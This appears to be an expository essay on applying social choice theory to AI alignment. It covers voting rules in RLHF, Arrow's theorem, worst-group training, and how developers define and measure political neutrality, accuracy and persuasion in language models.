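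*Multi-Winner Voting with Approval Preferences* (Lackner and Skowron, 2022) illustrates the idea with 100 voters who elect three of five candidates. Sixty-six voters approve of candidates a, b and c, 33 approve only of d, and one approves only of e. Electing the three most popular candidates, a, b and c, leaves 34 voters without a representative. Electing a, d and e gives everyone a representative, but the 66 voters then get only one seat, the same as the single supporter of e. Electing a, b and d gives two-thirds of the seats to roughly two-thirds of the voters.

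Two conditions make the idea exact. Suppose $n$ people choose a list of $k$ answers. Justified representation requires that whenever at least $n/k$ people all approve of the same answer, at least one of them approves of something on the list. The core is a stricter condition. A group $S$ can afford a set of answers $T$ if

$$\frac{|T|}{k} \le \frac{|S|}{n},$$

meaning that the set takes up no more of the list than the group makes up of the population. A list is in the core if no group can afford a set that all its members prefer to the list. Checking whether this is so is computationally hard.

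Both conditions have sharp thresholds. With three seats and 100 voters, a group needs at least 34 members to be entitled to a seat. The 33 supporters of d are one short, so even the committee of a, b and c satisfies justified representation.

The same thing happens to the opponents of a broad law on assisted dying. If the model lists two answers, a group must include at least half of all users to be guaranteed representation. If people approve of any answer they value at 0.5 or more, groups Y and Z both approve of C, but together they make up only 49 per cent of users. Justified representation therefore allows the list of A and B, which gives group Z a value of only 0.1.

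Listing B and C treats group Z better. If each reader relies on whichever answer they prefer, group X gets 0.9, group Y gets 1 and group Z gets 0.5. The average, 0.854, is also the highest of any pair. But group X can object that it is entitled to one of the two places and would rather use it for A, worth 1, than for B, worth 0.9. On this measure, the list of B and C is therefore outside the core. The list of A and C is in the core, but it halves what group Y gets. If the developer records only approvals, group X no longer has this objection, because its members approve of both A and B.

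| Rule | What the model gives | X | Y | Z | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority winner, maximal lotteries | A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.51 |
| Borda, average utility | B | 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.778 |
| Maximin, single answer | C | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.398 |
| Maximin, mixture | B 20%, C 80% | 0.42 | 0.6 | 0.42 | 0.474 |
| Random user's favourite | A 51%, B 30%, C 19% | 0.837 | 0.395 | 0.125 | 0.569 |
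| Best pair by average utility | B and C together | 0.9 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.854 |

The pair looks best partly because the example ignores the extra time it takes to read a second answer. Some uses, such as a one-line search summary, also have room for only one answer.

### The rule inside ordinary training

Standard RLHF implicitly uses the Borda rule to combine raters' preferences. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that if raters compare every pair of answers equally often and there is enough data, the fitted Bradley-Terry scores rank the answers by Borda count. This is because the best-fitting scores predict the same number of wins for each answer as it actually had, so an answer with more total wins needs a higher score.

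For the three answers on assisted dying, the fitted scores are 0.39 for B, 0 for A and −0.47 for C. These scores imply that B beats A 60 per cent of the time, but it actually loses 49 to 51. One score per answer cannot reproduce the results of all three contests, and B's large win over C raises its score above A's.

The final policy follows the Borda rule only if the penalty term doesn't hold it back from the highest-scoring answer. Suppose the starting model gives each answer a third of the time. With a penalty weight of 1, the trained policy gives B in 48 per cent of replies, A in 32 per cent and C in 20 per cent. With a weight of 0.1, it gives B 98 per cent of the time and C about once in 6,000 replies. The larger weight protects group Z because it keeps the policy close to a starting model that gives C a third of the time. If the starting model rarely gave C, a strong penalty would not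 protect the group.

Stronger preferences wouldn't help Group Z either. If B changed from nearly worthless to catastrophic for these users, their comparisons would stay the same, because each one records only that they prefer C. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that helps American students apply to college. Most users come from high-income families and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a federal aid programme for low-income students. Training on their comparisons teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less, which is slightly more convenient for most users but very costly for the students who need the money. If 80 per cent of users lose 0.1 from hearing about the grant and 20 per cent gain 1, mentioning it raises average utility by 0.12, but a majority vote would reject it by 80 to 20.

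Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, and they don't conclude that intensity should always prevail. They also show that when people's departures from the average follow the same distribution for every answer, under a mild further condition, ordinary training ranks answers in the same order as average utility. The Pell Grant case is different because one answer matters enormously to a few people and hardly at all to the rest.

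The Borda rule is also sensitive to near-duplicates, which Conitzer and colleagues consider a serious weakness for chatbots, since many candidate replies differ only in wording. Suppose the pool also contains a clumsy paraphrase of A that everyone ranks just below A. A wins every comparison with its paraphrase, so its average rises from 51 to 67 per cent, while B's falls from 65 to 60 per cent. Ordinary training would then favour A, even though nobody's views on assisted dying have changed.

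Raters can also exploit the rule. If 31 of the 51 per cent in group X falsely claimed to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 49.5 per cent, C's would rise to the same level, and A would win with 51 per cent. If everyone in group X did this, C would win, which is the worst result for them. Every reasonable voting rule sometimes rewards such misreporting, so a developer can't avoid the problem by replacing Borda.

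One alternative is Nash learning from human feedback, a training method that Gölz and colleagues show amounts to maximal lotteries when the penalty is not binding. It would pick A in the example only if people compared answers without error. Gölz and colleagues assume instead that each person's choices follow a Bradley-Terry model, so people often err when two answers are worth nearly the same to them. At a moderate level of consistency ($\beta = 5$, where $\beta$ multiplies differences in utility), people in group X choose A over B only 62 per cent of the time, while people in group Y choose B over A 99 per cent of the time. B then beats A by 61 to 39, and Nash learning picks B. A regains its majority only if people in group X choose it over B about 97 per cent of the time. Because people err less often when the difference in utility is larger, their error rates give information about the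 intensity of their preferences that error-free comparisons would not.

### From Arrow's theorem to an impossible model

The rules disagree, so it is natural to look for one that is fair by every reasonable standard. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that a short list of such standards is inconsistent. Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, applies his theorem to RLHF. Written out in full, the argument against a universally fair model runs as follows:

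1. Training requires a collective ranking of the answers. The ranking must be complete, so that it covers any two answers, and transitive, so that if A is above B and B is above C, then A is above C. The scores of a reward model always produce such a ranking.
2. The rule must work for any combination of individual rankings, because a developer cannot choose what people will prefer.
3. If everyone prefers A to B, then A must rank above B (the Pareto condition).
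4. The collective order of A and B must depend only on how people rank A against B, and not on what they think of C (independence of irrelevant alternatives).
5. There must be no dictator, a person whose preferences always become the collective ones.
6. A model is fair to everyone only if the rule behind it meets all these conditions.

By Arrow's theorem, no rule can meet conditions 1 to 5 together when there are three or more answers. Given the last premise, no model is fair to everyone.

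The theorem is proven, but one of its conditions, independence of irrelevant alternatives, is a questionable standard of fairness. Conitzer and colleagues describe weakening this condition as the usual way to avoid the theorem's conclusion when people provide only rankings. In the example of assisted dying, Borda ranks B above A only because C is in the pool. Without C, A would win by 51 to 49. Yet the comparisons with C are relevant to fairness because they show that A is the last choice of 49 per cent of users, while B is the last choice of nobody.

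Mishra concludes that developers should publish the voting rule they use, because companies that use different rules may end up with different models even if their raters have consistent preferences. This advice is sensible, but it rests only on the fact that different rules can give different results, as they do in the example with 23 voters.

Mishra's stronger claim, that RLHF cannot align a model with everyone, rests on a different theorem, by the economist Amartya Sen. Sen illustrates it with a prudish man, a lewd man and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. The prude most wants nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let the lewd man read it. The lewd man most wants the prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than have nobody read it. If each man may decide whether he reads it, the prude's choice rules out his reading it, and the lewd man's choice rules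 out nobody reading it. The only outcome left is that the lewd man reads it, but both men would prefer the prude to read it, so the Pareto condition rules out this outcome too.

Mishra's version for AI has two raters and three statements about a political party: that it is fascist, that it is not, and that its agenda is too complicated for either label. The rankings Mishra gives don't produce a contradiction, because the statement that the party is not fascist wins and there is no other statement that both raters prefer. Sen's theorem still holds, but it depends on people having preferences about each other's private choices. A steerable model could respect each user's choice about their own conversations, but it could not also satisfy users who care about what the model tells other people.

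Arrow's theorem also doesn't apply unchanged if the developer collects more than rankings. Suppose people report how much they value each answer, and the numbers are comparable between people. Average utility then ranks every pair using only what people say about those two answers, and it has no dictator. But the numbers are hard to make comparable. C would have a higher average than B if one unit of group Z's satisfaction counted for more than six units of anyone else's, and the ratings alone can't establish how one group's units compare with another's. People may also exaggerate. Conitzer and colleagues describe a rater who thinks an answer deserves 3 out of 10 and expects two others to give it 6. Reporting 0 instead of 3 lowers the average from 5 to 4, which is closer to the rater's own view, but leaves the median at 6.

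Another reply is that the outcome need not be a ranking. A policy can randomise or list several answers, so it can respond to a circular majority without declaring one option the best. A developer could even build several models, such as one per country. Conitzer and colleagues warn that this may divide people unnecessarily, that a national government may need a single system for all its citizens, and that systems with different goals may come into conflict.

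Another approach is to restrict the combinations of preferences that the rule has to handle. Suppose the answers lie on a line, such as from most to least favourable to assisted dying, and everyone likes an answer less the further it is from their favourite in either direction. Economists call such preferences single-peaked. Head-to-head majority voting then gives a consistent ranking (apart from ties) and meets all of Arrow's other conditions. Preferences in the 23-voter example cannot be single-peaked, because each option is somebody's last choice, and voters with single-peaked preferences never rank an option between two others last. Answers to questions that mix several issues, such as religion, cost and medical risk, may not fit on a line.

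Groups X, Y and Z, however, do have single-peaked preferences when the answers are ordered A, B, C. Majority voting ranks the answers in that order without inconsistency, but 49 per cent of users still get an answer worth 0 to them. A model therefore isn't necessarily fair because it escapes Arrow's theorem, or unfair because it fails one of the theorem's conditions. The theorem proves that every rule must violate at least one condition, but it doesn't show which violation is easiest to justify.

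### Training for the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, made an early attempt to replace the implicit rule with a deliberate one. They began with a theorem about how badly a single reward model can serve a group. They define a group's alignment gap as the reward it would get from a policy trained for it alone, minus the reward it gets from the shared policy, with both counted after the usual penalty. For a group $u$ that makes up a share $\eta(u)$ of the population, the gap is at least

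$$\text{constant} \times \epsilon \,(1 - \eta(u)),$$

where $\epsilon$ measures how distinctive the group's preferences are. The guaranteed minimum loss is therefore greater for smaller and more unusual groups. For equally distinctive groups, the bound would be about 1.65 times as high for one with 19 per cent of users as for one with 51 per cent. Chakraborty and colleagues call this an impossibility result, and it does prove that a single reward model cannot give every distinctive group its ideal policy. But no shared policy could do that when groups want incompatible things, and the bound doesn't reveal how large the gap is for a real model.

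Their method has two stages. An algorithm called expectation-maximisation first sorts the comparisons into groups and fits a reward model to each. It alternates between estimating which group's reward model best explains each rater's choices and refitting the models to match. The developer then trains one policy to maximise the reward of the worst-served group:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \min_{u} \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r_u(y)] \; - \; \lambda \, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

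Chakraborty and colleagues tested the need for this using film reviews and GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. Most of the simulated raters wanted positive sentiment and hardly cared about length, while a minority wanted concise text and hardly cared about sentiment. Ordinary training with one reward model produced very positive text but did not account for the preference for brevity. MaxMin-RLHF accounted for both preferences, and the researchers also reported improvements over existing methods with the larger Tulu2-7B.

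This was an easy case for the method. A review can be both positive and short, so serving the minority took little from the majority. On assisted dying, by contrast, moving from B to the best maximin mixture would reduce what group X gets from 0.9 to 0.42. It is also hard to identify the worst-served group, because only the differences between Bradley-Terry scores matter. Adding 10 to every score in one group's reward model would fit that group's comparisons equally well, but it could turn the worst-off group into the best-off one. Anyone using maximin with fitted rewards therefore has to decide what counts as zero for each group, which pairwise comparisons can't determine.

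Later researchers have tried to make such training less computationally demanding or more general. *MPO* (2025) criticises MaxMin-RLHF because balancing competing objectives makes training unstable, and because using several reward models and repeated reinforcement learning requires a lot of computation. It proposes combining diverse preferences in a post-processing step instead. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) addresses the problem that classical voting theory assumes a short list of options, whereas the options in alignment are all the possible settings of a model's parameters. It describes models in terms of their impact, which makes existing voting results applicable and allows a developer to train for social objectives other than average utility.

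Conitzer and colleagues proposed two more general designs. In one, a jury ranks the candidate replies to each prompt, and the developer combines the rankings using an openly chosen voting rule before passing them to the reward model. In the other, the developer trains a model to predict how people with given characteristics would rate a reply, simulates a representative sample of the population, and combines the simulated ratings. The second design needs fewer human judgements but depends on the simulated people resembling real ones. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that some of the work linking these training methods to social choice is still in preprint and is not settled practice.

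### Claims instead of preferences

All these rules start from how much people like each answer, which some philosophers think is the wrong place to start. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, argued that the central task is to find fair principles that people can endorse on reflection despite their moral disagreements, without first settling which morality is true. Gabriel and Keeling (2025), in *A Matter of Principle*, develop this into an account of alignment as the fair treatment of claims. They criticize the views that an AI system should follow human intentions, or that it should be helpful, honest and harmless. They think both views give too little guidance when a system affects several parties. They also think both rest on the wrong kind of justification, since neither takes seriously the need to justify a system's actions to the people affected. They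 argue that developers should instead align a system with principles produced by a fair process.

The objection extends to voting rules. Group Z might be disabled people who fear that a law on assisted dying will put pressure on them to end their lives, and who find that answer B ignores this. Or it might be people who find B's tone irritating. The two groups could report the same numbers, and every rule above would then treat them identically. Yet the disabled users, unlike the irritated ones, have more than a preference. They have a claim that calls for a reply. If the developer replies that B had the highest average, that explains how B won but gives them no reason to accept it.

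*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) gives a similar role to principles that set out the scope of each party's claims, and notes that this raises the question of who chooses the principles. It proposes choosing them through a fair process of social deliberation, whose results may vary between practices and local customs. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims* argues for some randomness in algorithmic decisions, drawing on the philosopher John Broome's view that fairness means respecting claims in proportion to their strength. For assisted dying, this would resemble the lottery that picks a random user's favourite answer, but give more weight to people with stronger claims.

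*Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* goes further and recommends focusing less on involving people in training and more on holding AI systems accountable. It compares these systems to unelected officials and to professionals in regulated industries. People accept the decisions of public health officials and car designers, even on morally controversial matters, because these decision-makers are indirectly overseen by democratic institutions and can give reasons that others can contest. The comparison is useful for decisions such as a refusal of treatment, which an affected person can appeal. It is less clear what an appeal would look like for a chatbot's slant on assisted dying, since no single conversation does much harm.

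The claims view is right that a reported preference leaves out the reason for it. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rater who saw two replies to a nonsense question and preferred the longer one. The rater had found the shorter reply dismissive, but someone who saw only the choice might infer a preference for detail. The paper's method, Grounded Constitutional AI, uses language models to turn such reasons, along with people's general statements about how AI should behave, into a written constitution. Participants preferred this constitution to one inferred from choices alone, both for their own use and for governing AI widely, although models trained on the two scored about the same on standard benchmarks.

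When people disagree about the principles themselves, a fair process still needs a rule for combining their views into a decision. Bell and colleagues group the general statements with a proportionally fair clustering method, so that people with different values remain represented in the list of candidate principles. They had to decide how many statements should entitle a value to its own cluster, and they set the minimum at three.

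## Factual accuracy and even-handed answers

Factual accuracy means making true statements with the right degree of confidence, which is a different goal from even-handedness, or treating opposing viewpoints with similar depth, care and respect. A voting rule can determine which answer on assisted dying people prefer, but not how many patients used an assisted dying law last year.

Factual accuracy and even-handedness don't guarantee each other. A model could write equally eloquent essays for and against a law and fill both with invented statistics. It could also mislead people without saying anything false. Jonathan Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, lists several ways to do this, including leaving out key facts, picking unrepresentative examples, and framing true facts so that they suggest something false.

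### Three kinds of question

How far the two goals conflict depends on the question:

| Kind of question | Example | What accuracy requires | What even-handedness requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual, with strong evidence | Is climate change occurring? | A clear answer | A fair account of why some people doubt it |
| Factual, but unsettled | How many jobs would a higher minimum wage cost? | The range of plausible estimates | The estimates that each side relies on |
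| A question of value | Should the government tax carbon? | Correct background facts | The best case for each side |

Accuracy and even-handedness mostly coincide on unsettled questions, because an accurate answer has to report more than one possibility. On questions of value, accuracy applies only to the facts that people use in their arguments. False balance arises when a model presents two positions as equally likely despite strong evidence for one of them.

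The Brier score, a standard measure of error in forecasts, shows how much this costs. It is the squared gap between the probability an answer conveys and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. If the evidence supports a claim with probability $p$ and the answer conveys probability $q$, the expected score is

$$p(1-p) + (p-q)^2.$$

The first term is unavoidable, and the second is the penalty for conveying the wrong confidence. An answer that treats both sides as equally likely to be right conveys $q = 0.5$. The penalty is then 0.0025 if $p$ is 0.55, but 0.22, almost 90 times as much, if $p$ is 0.97.

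Accuracy conflicts most sharply with fairness when one side of a political argument rejects a settled fact, because that side will hear an accurate answer as partisan. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, doubt that many controversies are this simple. They argue that most include a question of value, and suspect that most factual disputes are really about which sources to trust and how to interpret them.

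Assisted dying involves all three kinds of question. A model can give the official count of people who have used a law, explain that researchers may disagree about whether its safeguards prevent pressure on disabled patients, and set out the moral case for and against having the law. This removes much of the conflict between accuracy and even-handedness, but not all of it. Someone who denies that the climate is changing, for example, will probably object to any answer on carbon taxes that assumes it is.

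### Maximum equal approval

Stray proposes defining neutrality as "maximum equal approval". Under this definition, a model's answer to a controversial question should maximize the percentage of people who would say it fairly includes their perspective, while keeping that percentage equal on each side. A survey to measure approval would ask people whether the answer fairly represents their view among others, not whether it is the answer they want.

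Stray and colleagues state the idea formally. For a given prompt, let $a(y)$ and $b(y)$ be the two sides' approval of an answer $y$. An answer is on the Pareto frontier, written $F$ here, if no other answer would raise one side's approval without lowering the other's. The neutral answer is the one on the frontier with the least imbalance:

$$y^* \in F \quad \text{such that} \quad d\big(a(y^*), b(y^*)\big) \le d\big(a(y), b(y)\big) \quad \text{for every } y \in F.$$

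The measure of imbalance, $d$, can be the difference between the two scores, the absolute value of the logarithm of their ratio, or the negative of the lower score. If the frontier is continuous and each side has some answer that it approves of more than the other side does, all three select the single point on the frontier where both sides approve equally.

Suppose two sides disagree about a settled fact, and a developer must choose between two answers. The clear answer states the fact, and 80 per cent of one side call it fair but only 30 per cent of the other do. The vague answer says that the matter is complicated, and 60 per cent of each side call it fair. Both answers are on the frontier, since switching between them in either direction would lower one side's approval. All three versions of the rule select the vague answer, because it has the smaller gap (0 points against 50) and the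 higher minimum (60 per cent against 30). The developer could instead maximise approval across the whole population, but this also ignores which answer is true, and it would favour the clear answer only if more than 60 per cent of people were on the side that prefers it.

Stray replies that approval concerns whether an answer included a view fairly, not whether it endorsed the view. People can think a text reaches the wrong conclusion and still agree that it describes their position well. Perhaps most of the 70 per cent who reject the clear answer do so because it ignores their reasons or makes them sound foolish. The developer could then write a third answer that states the fact just as clearly, gives the best reasons for doubting it, and explains why the evidence outweighs them. If 65 per cent of one side and 62 per cent of the other called this answer fair, it would get more approval than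 the vague answer on both sides. The vague answer would then drop off the frontier, and the rule would select the new, accurate one.

The reply fails if people refuse to call an answer fair whenever it says they are wrong. Stray himself cites the hostile media effect, the well-replicated finding that people with strong views tend to see even balanced coverage as biased against them. He thinks it would be tiresome to hedge about the shape of the Earth for everyone, but he would include the best arguments for a flat Earth if the user believed in one or if an important policy depended on the question. He argues that people with opposing views deserve equal respect, even when their views are not equally good.

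A developer could also apply equal approval only to answers that are true and express the right amount of confidence. This would rule out the vague answer, which expresses less confidence than the evidence supports. But somebody would have to decide which facts are settled, and the losing side would probably dispute that decision too.

### What people on opposing sides approve of

Stray and colleagues tested equal approval on 20 divisive issues of value in the United States, including abortion, gun control and school vouchers. For each issue, they adapted ten Reddit posts into prompts, ranging from neutral to strongly partisan. Five models answered every prompt in their default style. GPT-5.4 also wrote an answer for each side, plus a balanced one with a short paragraph from each side and a closing sentence about trade-offs. The researchers recruited 7,434 Americans. Each participant stated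 their position on four issues and rated one answer on each, without knowing which model had written it.

The table gives average agreement with the statement "I approve of this AI response", from 0 (strongly disagree) to 1 (strongly agree):

| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, default | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
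| Grok 4.1, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Llama Maverick, default | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.4, conservative | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.4, liberal | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.4, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |

The balanced answer came closest to maximum equal approval on 60 per cent of issues. Each side's approval of it was only about 0.06 lower than for an answer that took their side, although the drop was much larger for conservatives on abortion. On issues of value, then, even-handedness seems to reduce approval less than such heated debates would suggest.

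The results only partly support Stray's distinction between inclusion and endorsement. Participants liked balanced answers much more than answers that took the opposing side, so they could approve of a text that did not endorse their view. But they rated answers that took their own side about as fair as balanced ones. If they had judged fairness independently of agreement, they should have rated these answers lower. Their ratings of whether an answer was biased and whether it included their view correlated strongly with their general approval.

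Some participants objected to balance itself. One wrote that school vouchers have no place at all and that there are no two sides to consider. Participants disliked balanced answers less often than the other kinds, but when they did, they complained more often that the answer credited a side that did not deserve it. Vouchers are largely a question of value, so a balanced answer about them doesn't necessarily misrepresent evidence. But the objection shows that people can be as sure about values as about facts, so a developer can't identify settled facts by asking users what they consider settled.

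Stray and colleagues expect equal approval to encourage accuracy, because each side will object to misleading arguments from the other. They leave this to future research.

### Training for truth and political lean

If accurate answers tended to favour one party, accuracy and even-handedness would conflict on many questions. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) found an early sign of this in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*. They trained reward models to score true statements above false ones, using four datasets of everyday, scientific and encyclopaedic facts and base models of three sizes, up to 6.9 billion parameters. They then used these models to score 13,855 pairs of political statements, one left-leaning and one right-leaning on the same topic. The left-leaning statements scored higher on average in 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and model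 size, and larger models usually leaned further left.

The researchers looked for explanations in the training data. Only about 2 per cent of one dataset and less than 1 per cent of the others was political, and they removed this material before training. They also trained a simple model that could learn only patterns in short sequences of words. It reproduced the political lean on a dataset of machine-written facts but not clearly on the other three, so style explains little of the result, and the cause remained unknown.

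The experiment does not show that left-wing statements are more often true. The models preferred left-leaning statements on labour unions but right-leaning ones on taxation and the death penalty. Many statements on these topics also express values, which cannot be true in the way a scientific fact is. Fulay and colleagues acknowledge that their models may have learned quirks of the datasets instead of truth, and that another language model, GPT-3.5, wrote the political statements they used.

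Later work has found a similar lean in finished chatbots. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) cites many studies that report a mild to strong left-leaning bias on polarised topics, although at least one found that the direction of the lean depended on the topic. In the 2026 test by Stray and colleagues, four of the five default models pleased liberals more than conservatives, but most of the defaults did better with conservatives on school vouchers and on whether the First Amendment should protect hate speech. Finished chatbots go through many kinds of training, so these studies cannot show whether training for truth caused the lean.

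Models' political lean also seems easy to change. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, the political economist Andrew Hall and two co-authors found that users overwhelmingly perceived a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models. A small change to the prompt made many models take a more neutral stance, which more users trusted. If such a small change is enough, at least part of the slant comes from how a model presents an issue rather than from the facts it has learned.

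### Persuasion and accuracy

Mill thought people should hear opposing views in their most persuasive form, and Stray and colleagues draw on this to justify giving the strongest fair arguments for each side. But a stronger case might also be less accurate. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, studied this in three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Participants discussed one of 707 political issues with a model instructed to persuade them. The researchers measured how many percentage points participants' agreement with a political statement moved compared with a control group. Another model checked 466,769 factual claims from the conversations, and its ratings correlated closely with those of professional fact-checkers (0.84).

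Overall, 81 per cent of the claims were accurate, but the most persuasive models and prompts tended to be less accurate. Telling a model to use facts and evidence made it more persuasive than telling it to tell stories or appeal to moral values, and 27 per cent more persuasive than a basic instruction to persuade. But telling the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence reduced its share of accurate claims from 78 to 62 per cent.

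Other changes had these effects, in percentage points:

| Change | Persuasion | Share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Using a reward model to pick the most persuasive reply (Llama 3.1) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Training on successful conversations (Llama 3.1) | +0.3 (not significant) | +4.9 |
| Replacing the August 2024 version of GPT-4o with the March 2025 version | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Telling a model to fabricate information (Llama 3.1 405B) | −0.7 (not significant) | −2.5 |

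The last row suggests that inaccurate claims were a by-product of the persuasive methods, not the reason they worked. Models persuaded people by making many factual claims, and made more mistakes when they did so. After accounting for the total number of claims, the researchers found no evidence that inaccurate claims made a conversation more persuasive. In the most persuasive conditions, models made 22.1 claims per conversation, of which 29.7 per cent were inaccurate. That is six or seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one in the average condition.

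Among models that the researchers trained for conversation in the same way, larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. The study therefore supports a warning about particular methods, not a general law that more persuasive arguments contain more errors. All the models also had instructions to persuade, so the error rates may not apply to a model explaining both sides.

The fabrication result raises a doubt about equal approval. Stray and colleagues rely on people to object to misleading arguments, yet participants were not significantly harder to persuade when a model was told to make things up. Equal approval has a safeguard that this experiment lacked, because people on the opposing side also judge each answer and have more reason to look for mistakes.

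### Following opinions or serving interests

A system that represents people politically could act as a delegate, voting as they would, or as a trustee, voting for what serves them best. Edmund Burke defended trusteeship in 1774, telling voters in Bristol that a representative owed them his judgement and would betray them if he sacrificed it to their opinion. *From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and Bakker, 2025) compared the two roles in four language models.

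They used GPT-4o to invent biographies of 100 diverse American voters. As a delegate, each model predicted how each voter would vote on a policy. As a trustee, it estimated how good a "yes" and a "no" vote would be for that person, on a scale from 0 to 100. In one version, it did this for six consecutive five-year periods and added up the estimates:

$$U(\text{yes}) = \sum_{t=0}^{5} \gamma^t u_t(\text{yes}), \qquad U(\text{no}) = \sum_{t=0}^{5} \gamma^t u_t(\text{no}).$$

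Here $u_t$ is the estimated benefit in period $t$. A discount factor $\gamma$ closer to 1 gives more weight to the distant future. The trustee votes for the option with the higher total. In a simpler version, the model gave only one short-term and one long-term estimate for each option.

The policies included contested ones and some on which experts largely agree. Without any voter's biography, all four models agreed with the experts on the latter and tended to take liberal positions on the former. The table shows the percentage of invented voters for whom each model supported a policy, first as a delegate and then as a trustee focused on the long term:

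| Policy | Claude Sonnet | Claude Haiku | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict carbon emissions | 68 → 98 | 79 → 100 | 75 → 100 | 77 → 100 |
| Increase immigration | 59 → 77 | 46 → 92 | 66 → 98 | 64 → 100 |
| Increase the minimum wage | 36 → 28 | 67 → 98 | 65 → 95 | 68 → 99 |
| Raise most tariffs | 63 → 99 | 57 → 91 | 60 → 56 | 64 → 3 |

Models acting as trustees replaced each voter's predicted opinion with their own estimate of the voter's interests. This usually moved votes towards the expert view on carbon emissions and similar issues, but on immigration it moved them towards the models' own opinions. The estimates were well founded where experts agreed, but reflected the models' bias where they didn't. Votes cast on behalf of Republicans and people on low incomes changed most, so trusteeship would override some groups' opinions much more than others'.

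Tariffs are an exception. The study treats the benefits of free trade as expert consensus, yet when acting as trustees, both Claude models supported higher tariffs on behalf of nearly everyone. The study also applies the label "expert consensus" to questions that depend partly on values. Experts can establish that vaccines are safe, but whether schools should require them also depends on how much weight people give to parental choice.

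The study shows that telling a model to care about people's long-term interests gives its own opinions more influence, including opinions that have little to do with evidence. Because the voters were fictional, the study cannot show whether the delegates predicted real people's votes correctly or whether the trustees served anyone's interests.

### How developers measure political bias

In July 2025, the White House ordered that AI models bought by US federal agencies be truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. Stray and colleagues observe that companies have since tuned their models against various tests of neutrality, although it remains unclear how to define neutrality or measure it at scale. A supplier could struggle to meet both requirements if its model stated a settled fact that one political party rejects.

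OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), published that October, describes a test with about 500 prompts. They cover 100 topics, each with five questions that range from charged liberal to charged conservative. GPT-5 grades the answers for five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint;
- amplifying the user's political language;
- expressing political opinions as the model's own;
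- covering one side more than another where several legitimate views exist;
- refusing to discuss politics without good reason.

Bias scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is better. The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107 at worst, and OpenAI reports that GPT-5 reduced bias by about 30 per cent. Charged prompts produced more bias than neutral ones, and charged liberal prompts produced the most.

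The five faults do not include inaccuracy, so a polite, balanced answer with false statistics could score well. The grader must also decide which views are legitimate, which is the point in dispute when a party rejects a settled fact. OpenAI left out web search, where the choice of sources could introduce bias, and began with American English.

OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01 per cent of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. This figure is hard to interpret because most conversations have nothing to do with politics. If one response in a thousand were political, 0.01 per cent of all responses would be 10 per cent of the political ones.

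Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), from November of that year, instead compares answers to paired requests, such as for essays in favour of Democratic and Republican healthcare policies. It uses 1,350 pairs on 150 topics. Claude Sonnet 4.5 grades whether a model engages equally well with both requests, whether it acknowledges opposing views, and whether it refuses. The scores for equal engagement were:

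| Model | Even-handedness |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

A pair of answers can be even-handed without each answer being balanced. Gemini had the highest score but was not among the four models that most often acknowledged opposing views. Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged them most often, but did so only 46 per cent of the time. The comparison between companies is also uneven, because Anthropic tested Claude with a system prompt (standing instructions from the developer) that asks for even-handedness but tested GPT-5 and Gemini without one. Anthropic acknowledges that such prompts can make an appreciable difference.

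Using one model to grade others adds further uncertainty. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on even-handedness for 92 per cent of pairs, more than the 85 per cent that Anthropic observed among human graders in a similar exercise. But graders that agree can still make the same mistakes. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* also notes that GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked.

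Stray and colleagues criticise developers' tests for relying on a single American liberal-conservative axis and for not asking people to judge the answers. They also call the tests proprietary and opaque, though this is less fair to Anthropic, which published its prompts and grading instructions. In their own data, views on labour unions and the death penalty fitted the axis poorly, so a model could look neutral on it and still favour one side of those debates.

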